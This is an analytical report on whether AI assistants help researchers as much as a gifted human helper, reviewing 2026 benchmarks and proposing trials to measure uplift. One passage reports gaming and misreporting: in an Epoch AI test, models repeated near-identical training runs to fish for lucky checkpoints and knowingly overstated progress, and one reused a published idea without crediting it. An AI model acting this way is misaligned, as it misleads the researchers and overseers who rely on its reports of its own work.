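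OpenAI said in October that it had posed about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results amount to a success rate of 9%. It regards 63% of the 372 as fully solved and most of the others as solved in special cases. Counting only the full solutions, the rate is 6%. If each failure cost as much as a success, the true cost of a result was about eleven times the cost of a successful attempt, or very roughly $1,000 to $11,000. That would still be much cheaper than employing a mathematician for a year.

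Choosing a test's problems in advance avoids the issue of unreported failures. In *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, Johnson describes a test of this kind, in which 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten research problems. Four AI systems together produced passing answers to seven of the ten, so a researcher using only one of them might have gotten fewer.

A low success rate matters less if people can tell the successes from the failures. Of OpenAI's October results, 42% come with complete computer-checked proofs. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three other proofs and 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. But if an AI answered ten questions about the causes of a war and got only one right, and all ten answers sounded equally convincing, the researcher might have been better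 off without them.

#### Whether the solutions are creative

djbinder found no evidence that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which can require more searching than insight. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of the results people had obtained over the past decade.

The proofs do seem to rely heavily on known ideas. Roman Sauer, another mathematician in Proofs and Prompts, had a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. He recognised it in the solutions to two of OpenAI's problems, which he considered almost as different as problems could be, and called both solutions "deeply creative". Human mathematicians also do much of their work by reusing tricks, but few know enough of them to do this across all of mathematics.

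However, people had already chosen and stated the problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom compiled a list of the problems that Paul Erdős left behind. Erdős had stated some of them ambiguously, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. AI's success with these problems depended partly on Bloom's work.

Counting discoveries also isn't enough in software security, the other field where discovery has clearly accelerated. *How much has discovery accelerated?* reports that the number of known flaws has generally grown more slowly in the more severe categories.

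### Designing experiments

Most researchers don't have a precise conjecture to prove. They have to choose an experiment, look at the result and choose another.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight AI research tasks, including selecting training data and making models resist malicious prompts. The model being tested describes an experiment, a separate coding agent writes all the code and runs the experiment, and the model reads the report before deciding what to do next. It can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, over five days.

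For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same time limits and coding agent, but could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results. At least two of them attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted.

The main measure is how efficiently each side used the computing time. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay.

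Of these tests, TasteVal probably comes closest to a comparison with a gifted helper, because its standard is the best of several specialists. Its result, a 2.3-fold gain in efficiency, is roughly like having 2.3 times as much computing power, which in Greenblatt's formula makes AI research about 1.45 times as fast (2.3^0.45). A researcher as good as those experts would gain about 45% by letting the model choose the experiments, in addition to any gain from faster coding. If the result carries over from small tasks to real projects, that 45% alone would reach the bottom of the range for a gifted helper.

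These results may not carry over to real research, which often lacks the fast and accurate score that each task had. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score and told the model only that they would assess its work. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few tasks, the fall could be due to chance, and the comparison favored the experts, who had been able to see their scores.

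The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The best experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same training run, and ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

#### The next experiment in a biology laboratory

AI did much worse in a test based on laboratory biology. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from the records of real projects in drug discovery and genomics. The agent sees what the scientists knew at the time and has to decide what to do. Reilly and colleagues mark its answer against criteria based on what the laboratory actually decided.

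The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. The five agents did better at describing evidence than at acting on it:

| What the criterion asked for | Average share met | Criteria that no agent met |
|---|---|---|
| Identify what something is | 47% | 32% |
| Reconstruct or explain | 38% | 37% |
| Qualify a claim | 33% | 39% |
| Combine evidence | 31% | 38% |
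| Read or calculate a quantity | 30% | 46% |
| Choose, commit or rank | 21% | 64% |

Thirteen criteria concerned which experiment should come first, and no agent met any of them.

In one task, a compound that kills cells also strongly activated a signalling pathway, but nobody had tested whether the pathway caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it second. When Reilly and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to put first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a mere correlate, the model's score rose from 20% to 75%. Similar one-sentence hints corrected the main decision in all five tasks where the researchers tried them.

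The agent evidently had the knowledge it needed. A good supervisor might give such a hint without thinking about it, so the result is encouraging for an experienced biologist who wants help. But whoever wrote these hints knew the answer, and a beginner might not know which sentence to add.

LabBench probably makes AI look worse than it is. Reilly and colleagues report no scores for human biologists, who might also disagree with the laboratory's decisions. They work for a company that offers to produce this kind of task for AI developers, and the company benefits if models appear to need training on such tasks.

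The difference from TasteVal makes sense, because a model that chose a poor experiment there could see the score and try something else. In LabBench, it had to commit to a decision without learning how it turned out. Biologists usually have to wait weeks for a result, so it matters more to them that a helper chooses well the first time.

### Inventing methods and finishing projects

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. In the published method, an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper on this method, and each got 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access.

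Sol's method achieved 15% of the published method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's did not improve performance. Both models overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until a lucky one looked like progress. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

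Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, already knew about the published method. They did better but still didn't match its results, so a lack of ideas can't be the whole problem. Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method, but it never mentioned where the idea came from.

No person attempted this task. The models also had to beat a method that people had published because it worked, and many of the ideas researchers try don't work. A gifted person with the same computing time might well have failed to match it too. But the misleading reports make the models look worse than a gifted person, since most people who found nothing would admit it.

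In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on entire projects. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two papers that were not yet public, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agent had six days, $3,000 worth of AI use and additional computing power for experiments. The two papers' authors then graded its work as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

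They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and its first ideas resembled the authors' own, but it gave up on those ideas after small, quick tests. For the personas paper, it had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on one approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised its drafts, it added caveats instead of rethinking the experiments. It finished with more than half its AI budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in different software, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the projects.

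The authors may have been harsh, since they knew an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the questions, which they had worked on for months. A gifted newcomer probably couldn't have written a NeurIPS paper in six days either. But such a person would have been more likely to use the remaining time and money, or to say the question was still open.

These are also only two projects. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better in TasteVal, where it was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts. The main difference is probably that every TasteVal task came with a score, so the model didn't have to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis and colleagues' agent seems to have gone wrong in making that decision. Someone with a measurable problem could gain a great deal from such agents even if they never invent anything.

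#### How much invention to expect

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the final solutions that models submitted in TasteVal. It classified all of them as tuning a known recipe, combining existing parts or modifying one of those parts, and none as having a truly new component.

But the experts didn't invent anything either. About 72% of their solutions combined existing parts, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% modified a part. Forty hours of computing may be too little for either a person or an AI to invent something. Gifted people may also be known for originality because of a few good ideas over many years, which would be hard to detect in a week-long test.

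There are some signs of improvement. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image-recognition program as fast as possible. Older models mostly adjusted settings such as the length of training, while Fable made new changes to the program's design. But Prime Intellect, an AI company that ran a similar contest with small language models, found no fundamentally new method from any model, including Fable 5.

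### Choosing questions and judging ideas

Choosing a good question can be worth more than any amount of efficient work on a bad one. TasteVal gave every model a problem to work on, so it didn't test how well models choose questions.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements, revised their scores and said how confident they were. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which researchers had a strong preference, and estimated that another researcher would agree with 77% of those preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%.

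Guessing would give a score of 50% on average, but with only 92 pairs, luck could easily produce anything from 40% to 60%. Fable 5's score is at the edge of that range. The gap between the model and people is harder to explain by luck, and it fits Wentworth's experience that AI's suggestions for what to do next were mostly useless.

A reader of *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and Fable 5. The reader calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. More reasoning seems to help, since Fable 5 scored only 48% on its lowest reasoning setting. Another limitation is that the test measures agreement with researchers, who could be wrong about which proposals would succeed.

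In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, and compared them with work that researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of that work but fell far behind on specific approaches. The comparison tests whether AI thinks of the same things as other researchers, so a brilliant idea that nobody else had would score badly, even though people hope to get such ideas from a gifted colleague.

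In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own questions and produced five papers without any research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers good enough, or nearly good enough, for a workshop but not for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody checked these reviewers against human ones, so the ratings are only a rough guide.

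#### Better studies of less interesting questions

The most informative test of question choice comes from political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. They also condensed papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar in the field, into proposals in the same format. PhD candidates and AI graders then compared pairs of proposals without knowing which came from Snyder.

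For each pair, the graders said which design would answer its question more convincingly. They preferred GPT-4's design to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but usually preferred the designs of models released in 2026. Older models often just compared states with and without a policy, while the newer ones looked for natural experiments, in which events outside people's control create fair comparison groups.

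Graders also judged which study would teach people more about something important, assuming nobody knew the results yet. They still usually chose Snyder's papers over the best models' work.

Snyder was at a disadvantage on design. Some of the papers are decades old, and political scientists' standards for showing cause and effect have risen since. Snyder also had to find the data and carry out the studies, while a proposal can look convincing even if the data don't exist. Still, a student who needed a good design could probably get excellent help from these models.

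The result on questions is less certain because the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether political science questions have an objective quality that an AI could learn to recognise. If they don't, it would also be hard to show that a gifted helper chooses better questions.

### Reliability

Even a brilliant helper can become a burden if the researcher has to check everything. A research project has many steps, and small error rates compound. If an assistant has, say, a 97% chance of getting each of 20 steps right and nobody checks its work, its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.97^20, or about 54%. If the researcher catches and fixes nine errors in ten, the chance rises to about 94%, but the checking takes time.

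A gifted person would usually make at least one mistake in 20 steps too, but AI's mistakes can be in places where a researcher wouldn't think to look. In one of Reilly and colleagues' tasks, five agents had to choose a way of cutting DNA into fragments. All five looked at where the graph of fragment sizes peaked and ignored a broad shoulder beside the peak, a sign of uncut DNA. Asking a second model to check the first might not have helped, since they all made the same mistake.

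Errors are more dangerous when they all make the result look better. Someone who checks a random tenth of an analysis will get a fair idea of how many careless mistakes it contains, but may not notice that the assistant ran the experiment 12 times and reported the best run. The models in Epoch AI's test did something similar. Kirgis and colleagues, however, found no sign that their agent had hidden or misrepresented its results. The agent started with exciting claims and dropped them as the evidence against them grew.

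### Whether this amounts to general ability

People who do very well on one kind of reasoning test usually do well on others, which is why "rare general ability" is a useful description of a person. If a colleague had proved the Riemann hypothesis, we would expect them to understand why a lucky result needs repeating. An AI's success at a very hard task is a much weaker sign that it can do an easier one.

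In political science, AI research and biology, AI had more trouble deciding what was worth doing than doing or explaining it. In political science, graders admired the models' designs but were less impressed by their questions. In AI research, models ran an efficient series of experiments but were poor at judging proposals. In biology, they correctly identified measurements more than twice as often as they chose the right course of action. These tests use different measures, so we can't say in which subject AI is best.

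Checkable answers explain part of this, because AI can make many attempts if something reliably rejects the bad ones. But the models also did well at designing studies of American elections, and a computer can't check whether those designs are good. Perhaps this is because political scientists largely agree on what makes a design convincing and have written a great deal about it, though they agree much less about which questions are important.

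The evidence is also limited for many parts of research. None of these tests includes interviewing people, working in an archive or running a field study, and the biology trial described earlier found no clear benefit when beginners used AI for practical laboratory work. Mollick's literature course is an encouraging example from the humanities, but it is only one, and creating a course is different from discovering something new about Auden.

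How much this matters depends on what the researcher already does well. An established scientist with more good questions than time can get a lot from an assistant that is excellent at proofs, designs and measurable problems. AI could also help the ecology student, who has ten years of bird counts and a half-formed question, to design the analysis, and it could probably explain the statistics very well. But the student also needs to know whether the question is worth spending the next three years on, and on present evidence a gifted colleague would still be better at judging that.

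## Measurements that would test the claim

To find out whether an AI assistant helps a researcher as much as a highly gifted person does, someone would have to pair some researchers with the assistant and others with such a person.

Each reading of the claim needs its own comparison:

| Reading | Who to compare | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | AI working alone and gifted people working alone, on the same projects | Experts clearly prefer the gifted people's work |
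| Help | Researchers with AI and researchers with a gifted helper | The researchers with a gifted helper produce clearly more of value |
| User | Ordinary researchers with AI and gifted researchers without it | The gifted researchers still do clearly better |

To test the claim as one about ability, organisers could give an AI and a gifted person the same project, then ask experts which result is better without telling them who produced each. People who think assistants already match a gifted person should expect no overall preference. Doubters should expect experts to prefer the gifted person's work, especially if the participants also had to choose the question. People who think a single overall comparison is misleading should expect the AI to win easily in some subjects and lose badly in others. If experts prefer the person's work 75% of the time, about 29 pairs of projects should be enough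 to detect the preference. A 60% preference would take about 190 pairs.

Supporters of the claim should expect ordinary researchers with AI to catch up with gifted ones, while doubters should expect them to stay well behind. People who hold the third view should expect the result to depend on what the ordinary researcher lacks, since AI can supply statistical skill more easily than good questions.

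The forum post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests a related test, comparing a ten-year-old with AI to a senior engineer with AI. This would show how much skill still matters when everyone has AI, but it would not settle the user reading. Suppose an ordinary researcher produces 1 unit of work alone and 4 with AI, while a gifted one produces 4 alone and 20 with AI. AI widens the gap between them from fourfold to fivefold, but the ordinary researcher with AI matches the gifted one without it. A test of the user reading therefore has to compare ordinary researchers using AI with gifted researchers working without it.

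### A trial with gifted helpers

The direct test of the help reading is a trial with three groups:

1. Recruit researchers who have their own projects, and record how much each has produced in recent years.
2. Use chance to give each of them no helper, an AI assistant or a full-time gifted human helper for six months.
3. Collect everything they finish during the trial and in the following year.
4. Ask experts who don't know which group each researcher was in to judge how much the work is worth.

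Someone should first rewrite all the results in the same plain format, because experts might recognise AI-written prose. The extra year is needed because the benefits of choosing a better project may take a while to appear.

The main views predict different results. These figures are illustrations of value uplift, relative to researchers with no helper:

| View | With AI | With a gifted helper |
|---|---|---|
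| Assistants fall short | 1.2 | 2 |
| Assistants already match a gifted helper | 2 or more | 2 |
| Outside delays limit research | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The group with gifted human helpers would show how much any helper could have added. Without that group, a 10% gain with AI would be hard to interpret, because either weak AI or outside delays could explain it. To test whether researchers' habits limit the gain, organisers could also give half of the AI group a week of training and help with reorganising their work.

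A confidence interval entirely below 1 for the AI group's output divided by the human-helper group's output would show that current AI assistants help this kind of researcher less than a highly gifted person would.

#### How many researchers it would take

Researchers differ so much in output that small gains are hard to detect. Measuring output on a logarithmic scale helps, because a doubling then counts the same whether someone starts from one paper or ten. Suppose the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of output is 0.8. Someone one standard deviation above a typical researcher then produces e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as much.

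A common rule gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level:

people per group ≈ 16 × variance ÷ effect²

Each group needs 16 × variance ÷ effect² people, where the variance is 0.8² = 0.64 and 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. A doubling is an effect of ln 2 = 0.693, so detecting it takes 16 × 0.64 ÷ 0.693², or about 21 people per group. Detecting a 1.2-fold gain takes about 308 per group, because the effect is only ln 1.2 = 0.182.

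But the more important comparison is between the AI and the gifted helper. If the helper doubles output and the AI multiplies it by 1.4, the two groups' output differs by a factor of 1.43, and detecting that difference takes about 80 people per group.

The study would cost about $94,000 for every three researchers, one in each group. This assumes that six months of a gifted helper costs $60,000, six months of an AI subscription costs $1,200, and the expert ratings cost $1,500 per researcher. Researchers in the two groups without AI would also want compensation, estimated here at $14,000 each. In METR's survey, the median respondent would have given up 29% of their pay to keep AI, and the estimate applies that share to six months' pay at $8,000 a month.

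| Difference between two groups | Researchers per group | Cost of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 21 | $2 million |
| 1.43 times | 80 | $7.5 million |
| 1.2 times | 308 | $29 million |

Adjusting for each researcher's earlier output would let the trial use fewer people. If earlier and later output had a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment would leave 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 of the original variance, so about half as many people would be enough.

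It is harder to show that two kinds of help are equal. Even if the AI and the gifted helper were equally useful, a trial without that adjustment would need about 330 people per group to show that they were within a factor of 1.2 of each other. A small trial that found no clear difference would therefore not confirm the claim.

#### What could go wrong

Some researchers would refuse to risk losing AI for six months. After its own trouble with refusals, METR considered shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay. It also considered randomly assigning AI to people rather than to tasks. Participants could then no longer hold back the tasks for which they most wanted AI, but more people might refuse to join, and the trial would be less likely to detect a real effect. METR (2026) adds that trials may keep getting more expensive, because the extra effort of working without AI grows as AI improves.

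Organisers could instead let every participant keep using AI and give half of them a gifted helper. Few people would refuse those terms. This would show how much a gifted person adds for someone who already has AI, which is useful to know before hiring one, but it wouldn't show whether the person or the AI helps more.

The human helpers might use AI themselves. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, found AI-written text in 29% of American science and engineering dissertations filed in 2026, although fewer than 5% of that year's dissertations disclosed any AI use. Suppose a gifted helper doubles a researcher's output without AI and triples it with AI. If 29% of the helpers secretly used AI, the geometric mean of their group's gains would be about 2.25 instead of 2, and an AI that matched an unaided gifted person would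 appear to fall short. Blocking AI on the helpers' computers would be safer than relying on them to report using it.

Finally, the assistants would change during the trial, perhaps by as much as the two models in METR's pilot differed. The organisers' result would be out of date by publication if they kept one model throughout, or an average of several models if they upgraded.

One solution is to keep the model used in the large trial and compare it with its successors in much smaller trials. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that testing each new model would cost around $10,000, using about 50 tasks that each take an engineer with AI an hour. Using experts in a field such as AI research might cost ten times as much. If the large trial found an uplift of 1.4, and a new model then made people 1.3 times as productive as the old one did, the updated estimate would be 1.4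 × 1.3, or about 1.8. That estimate could be too high because, according to the post, AI companies have strong reasons to train models on the kinds of valuable, easily checked tasks that such comparisons use.

### Taking AI away for a month

METR suggests asking people again how much they would give up to keep AI, but this time with a real chance of losing it for a month. It also suggests asking employers the same question, and asking about other tools for comparison.

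To get honest answers, a study could ask each employer to name the smallest payment it would accept for a researcher to go without AI for a month. A computer then picks a price at random. If that price is at least as high as the one the employer named, the employer receives it and the researcher loses AI for the month. Otherwise, the researcher keeps AI and the employer receives nothing. The employer gains nothing by exaggerating, because naming a higher price can only make it miss an offer it would have been glad to take.

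These prices can give an estimate of value uplift. If a month's work is worth *V* with AI and the uplift is *U*, the same month without AI is worth *V* ÷ *U*. Then

loss from a month without AI = *V* × (1 − 1/*U*)

The loss is 29% of the month's value if the uplift is 1.4, and 50% if it is 2. METR's median answer was also 29%, but that was a share of salary, and a month's work is usually worth more to an employer than that month's salary.

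The test is much more relevant if the same employers say how much they would want to be paid for losing the AI for a month and for losing a brilliant research assistant for a month. Supporters of the claim should expect them to ask at least as much for losing the AI. If employers consistently wanted far more for losing the person, that would be evidence against the claim that the AI helps as much.

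A month may be too short to notice the loss of someone who mainly contributes good ideas. During a month without AI, researchers can postpone work they need it for, which would make AI look less useful than it is. Some may also be out of practice at writing code by hand, which would make AI look more useful than it is.

The random price also creates a small trial. Among researchers whose employers named the same price, chance decides who loses AI, so organisers can compare the output of those who lose it with that of those who keep it. Detecting a 1.4-fold difference would take about 90 people in each group, or more if output varies more from month to month than over longer periods. If the payments averaged $3,000, covering the 90 people who lose AI would cost about $270,000.

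### Surveys and work records

METR considers managers and productivity researchers closer than workers to being experts on whether AI is worth the money, so it recommends asking them about the gain instead. But managers can be wrong too. Platformer's *The AI productivity paradox* reports that managers say AI makes them more productive, while workers don't. A manager who finds AI useful for summaries and emails might assume that the researchers they manage gain as much.

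Chan and colleagues propose asking researchers to what extent AI could replace a newly hired junior colleague. Asking the same about the best assistant they have ever had would test the claim more directly. Such surveys need enough respondents and precise questions. METR (2026) thought a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about the risk, partly because of the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

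#### How long the work would take by hand

Records of finished work avoid some of these problems. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to make each accepted change without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate for each change and added up each person's hours for each day.

In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of the days contained more than 24 hours of such work, up from 2.0% a year earlier. The earlier figure is only two days out of 101, and the share was 1.0% or less in the next two quarters. The rise since then is clearer, beginning in the first quarter of 2026, when the share reached 5.1%.

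An engineer with a gifted helper could produce roughly 24 hours of ordinary work in a day, with eight hours from the engineer and sixteen from a helper who works eight hours at twice the speed. On a few days, then, AI may have sped up coding as much as a gifted helper would. On about three-quarters of days, the estimate was below 12 hours. That doesn't show that AI helped less on those days, because the estimate leaves out work such as meetings and reviewing other people's code.

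Like other measures of speed, Epoch AI's figures are only an upper bound on the gain, so they can't prove a large gain, though a low figure could be evidence against one. The AI judges also disagreed, and for a typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

There are two good ways to check the method. One is to pay engineers to write a random sample of the changes by hand and compare their times with the estimates. The other is to give the AI judges code that people wrote in 2019. If the judges also estimated more than 24 hours of work for 8% of the days in 2019, the method would be overestimating the work.

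#### Other measures

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research, and several could be useful in other fields:

- **Researchers' time.** Software would record how long people spend designing experiments, writing code, instructing AI and checking its output.
- **Defects.** Organisations would check random samples of AI-generated code and analysis for errors, and record whether a person had reviewed them.
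- **Headcount and performance.** Companies would track how many researchers they employ and how widely the researchers' performance varies.
- **Spending on computing.** A rising share of the research budget might mean that AI was replacing people.

The time records would add information that benchmarks don't provide. METR (2026) explains that even if a model succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length, people can't hand over all shorter tasks, because some are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. To estimate the speed-up, we would need to know how long people spend prompting the model, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves.

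Still, time records would not show whether the finished work was valuable. Someone who spends half the day reviewing an AI's output may be getting an enormous amount done or just correcting its mistakes. The defect checks would be more informative if organisations also applied them to the work of human assistants.

The best records may also be secret. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually good access to the company's internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica reports that METR investigated for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's estimates of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If so thorough an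 investigation leaves that much uncertainty about the whole company, a few figures from its records are unlikely to settle how much AI helps each researcher.

### Counting good projects by one person

The argument from missing results would be easier to test if people counted only one-person projects that were good enough to matter. An app might count if it had 1,000 active users a year after release. A paper might count if a selective journal accepted it or another team reproduced its main result.

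The standard for judging research has to stay the same from year to year. Journal acceptance doesn't meet this requirement, because a journal that publishes 100 papers a year will still publish 100 if every submission becomes twice as good. Any number of results can replicate, but replication takes time. Experts could also rate a mix of old and new solo papers with the dates removed. Older projects have had longer to attract users, so each project should be judged at the same age.

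Both sides should say in advance how large a rise they expect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Because Greenblatt had given a number, METR's estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic could count as evidence against that forecast.

The predicted increase in successful projects depends on whether AI helps people make more projects or better ones. Suppose the natural logarithm of a project's value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8, and a project succeeds if that logarithm is at least two standard deviations above the average. About 2.3% of projects succeed without AI. If AI doubles the value of each project, 12.8% succeed, which is 5.6 times as many. If AI instead lets people make twice as many projects of the same quality, only twice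 as many succeed.

If a fifth of makers use AI seriously and the rest carry on as before, the total number of good projects rises as follows:

| What AI does for its users | Good projects, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Makes each project 1.2 times as valuable | 1.14 times |
| Doubles the number of projects | 1.2 times |
| Doubles the value of each project | 1.9 times |

A high bar for counting a project as good makes improvements in quality easier to detect. Assuming AI users did no more projects than before, a rise of less than 10% in the number of good ones would mean that AI had made their projects at most about 1.15 times as valuable. That would be strong evidence that AI helps less than a highly gifted person would.

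A big rise in good solo projects would be harder to interpret, since it could also come from newcomers or from people leaving teams to work alone. Counting good team projects too would help show whether people had just moved to solo work, and tracking the same people over time would show whether they were doing more good work than before. The rise would also be more convincing evidence that AI helped if it were largest in the fields where AI is most useful.

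### Demand for research assistants

If AI can do the work of a gifted helper for the price of a subscription, we would expect fewer researchers to hire human assistants. Economics is a good place to look because authors often thank their assistants in print. *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?* (Wallsten, 2026) examined all 11,718 working papers that the US National Bureau of Economic Research issued from 2018 to October 2026. The share thanking a research assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT to 37% after it. Authors who published in both periods thanked assistants three to five percentage points less often after ChatGPT.

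This decline is small, and AI may not have caused it. About one in 20 recent papers disclosed AI use, but the decline was mostly outside the fields with more disclosed use. The exception was a series about statistical methods. Of its 28 papers in 2026, two thanked an assistant and eight disclosed AI use. Wallsten noticed this only after looking at every field, so it could be a coincidence.

The acknowledgements also lag behind hiring, because papers come out long after the research begins. Many of the 2026 papers probably relied on assistants hired before coding agents were reliable. Wallsten's own paper may be a better guide to future research practice, because Claude carried out the study under Wallsten's direction, including reading the acknowledgements, and ChatGPT repeated it independently.

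Companies' hiring can change sooner. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior positions made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring. By August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) describes interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, where people reported few layoffs but less hiring. Anthropic sells Claude, and companies that use it are not typical employers.

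Even if AI caused a fall in hiring, it might not help as much as the people it replaced. Suppose an assistant costs $5,000 a month and does work worth $8,000, and AI can do half of that work for $200. Once the researcher has the AI, an assistant would add only the other $4,000 of work. That is less than the assistant's pay, so the researcher wouldn't hire one, even though the AI is only half as helpful.

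Cuts in research funding could also reduce hiring. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) points out in *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?* that anyone who expects AI to replace economics assistants should ask whether it will replace graduate students and professors too. If there were fewer professors, there would be fewer people to assist.

Steady hiring would be just as ambiguous. Chan and colleagues argue that people could become more valuable before full automation, because they do the work that AI still can't. Universities also hire assistants partly to train them, and may keep doing so even if AI is better at the job.

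A more informative measure would be the premium employers pay for exceptional people over ordinary assistants. That premium should shrink if AI can replace a gifted helper, and grow if AI mainly replaces routine work. Hiring managers at Anthropic now put more emphasis on judgement and working independently, and less on technical knowledge and carrying out tasks. This fits a growing premium, though the evidence comes from only one company.

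### Which tests to run first

This ranking weighs how much we would learn from each test against its cost. Apart from the figures for comparing models, the costs are rough guesses based on the assumptions above.

| Rank | Test | What it would show | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take AI away for a month, with prices for AI and for a gifted assistant | How much current AI is worth to real researchers, and whether their employers value a person more | $300,000 |
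| 2 | Count good one-person projects | Whether the missing results have appeared | Under $100,000 |
| 3 | Three-group trial | Whether AI helps as much as a gifted person | $7.5 million |
| 4 | Compare old and new models | How quickly the help is improving | $10,000–$100,000 per model |
| 5 | Estimate the unaided effort behind code | An upper limit on time saved in programming | Under $50,000 |
| 6 | Survey managers | Whether informed people think AI could replace a gifted helper | Under $50,000 |
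| 7 | Track demand for assistants | Whether employers are replacing people, for whatever reason | Under $50,000 |

The three-group trial would be the most informative, but it would cost about 25 times as much as taking AI away for a month. The cheaper test could also help organisers decide how large the trial should be. A few dozen researchers per group might be enough if employers wanted three times as much compensation for losing a brilliant assistant as for losing AI, but the trial would need hundreds if the amounts were about the same.
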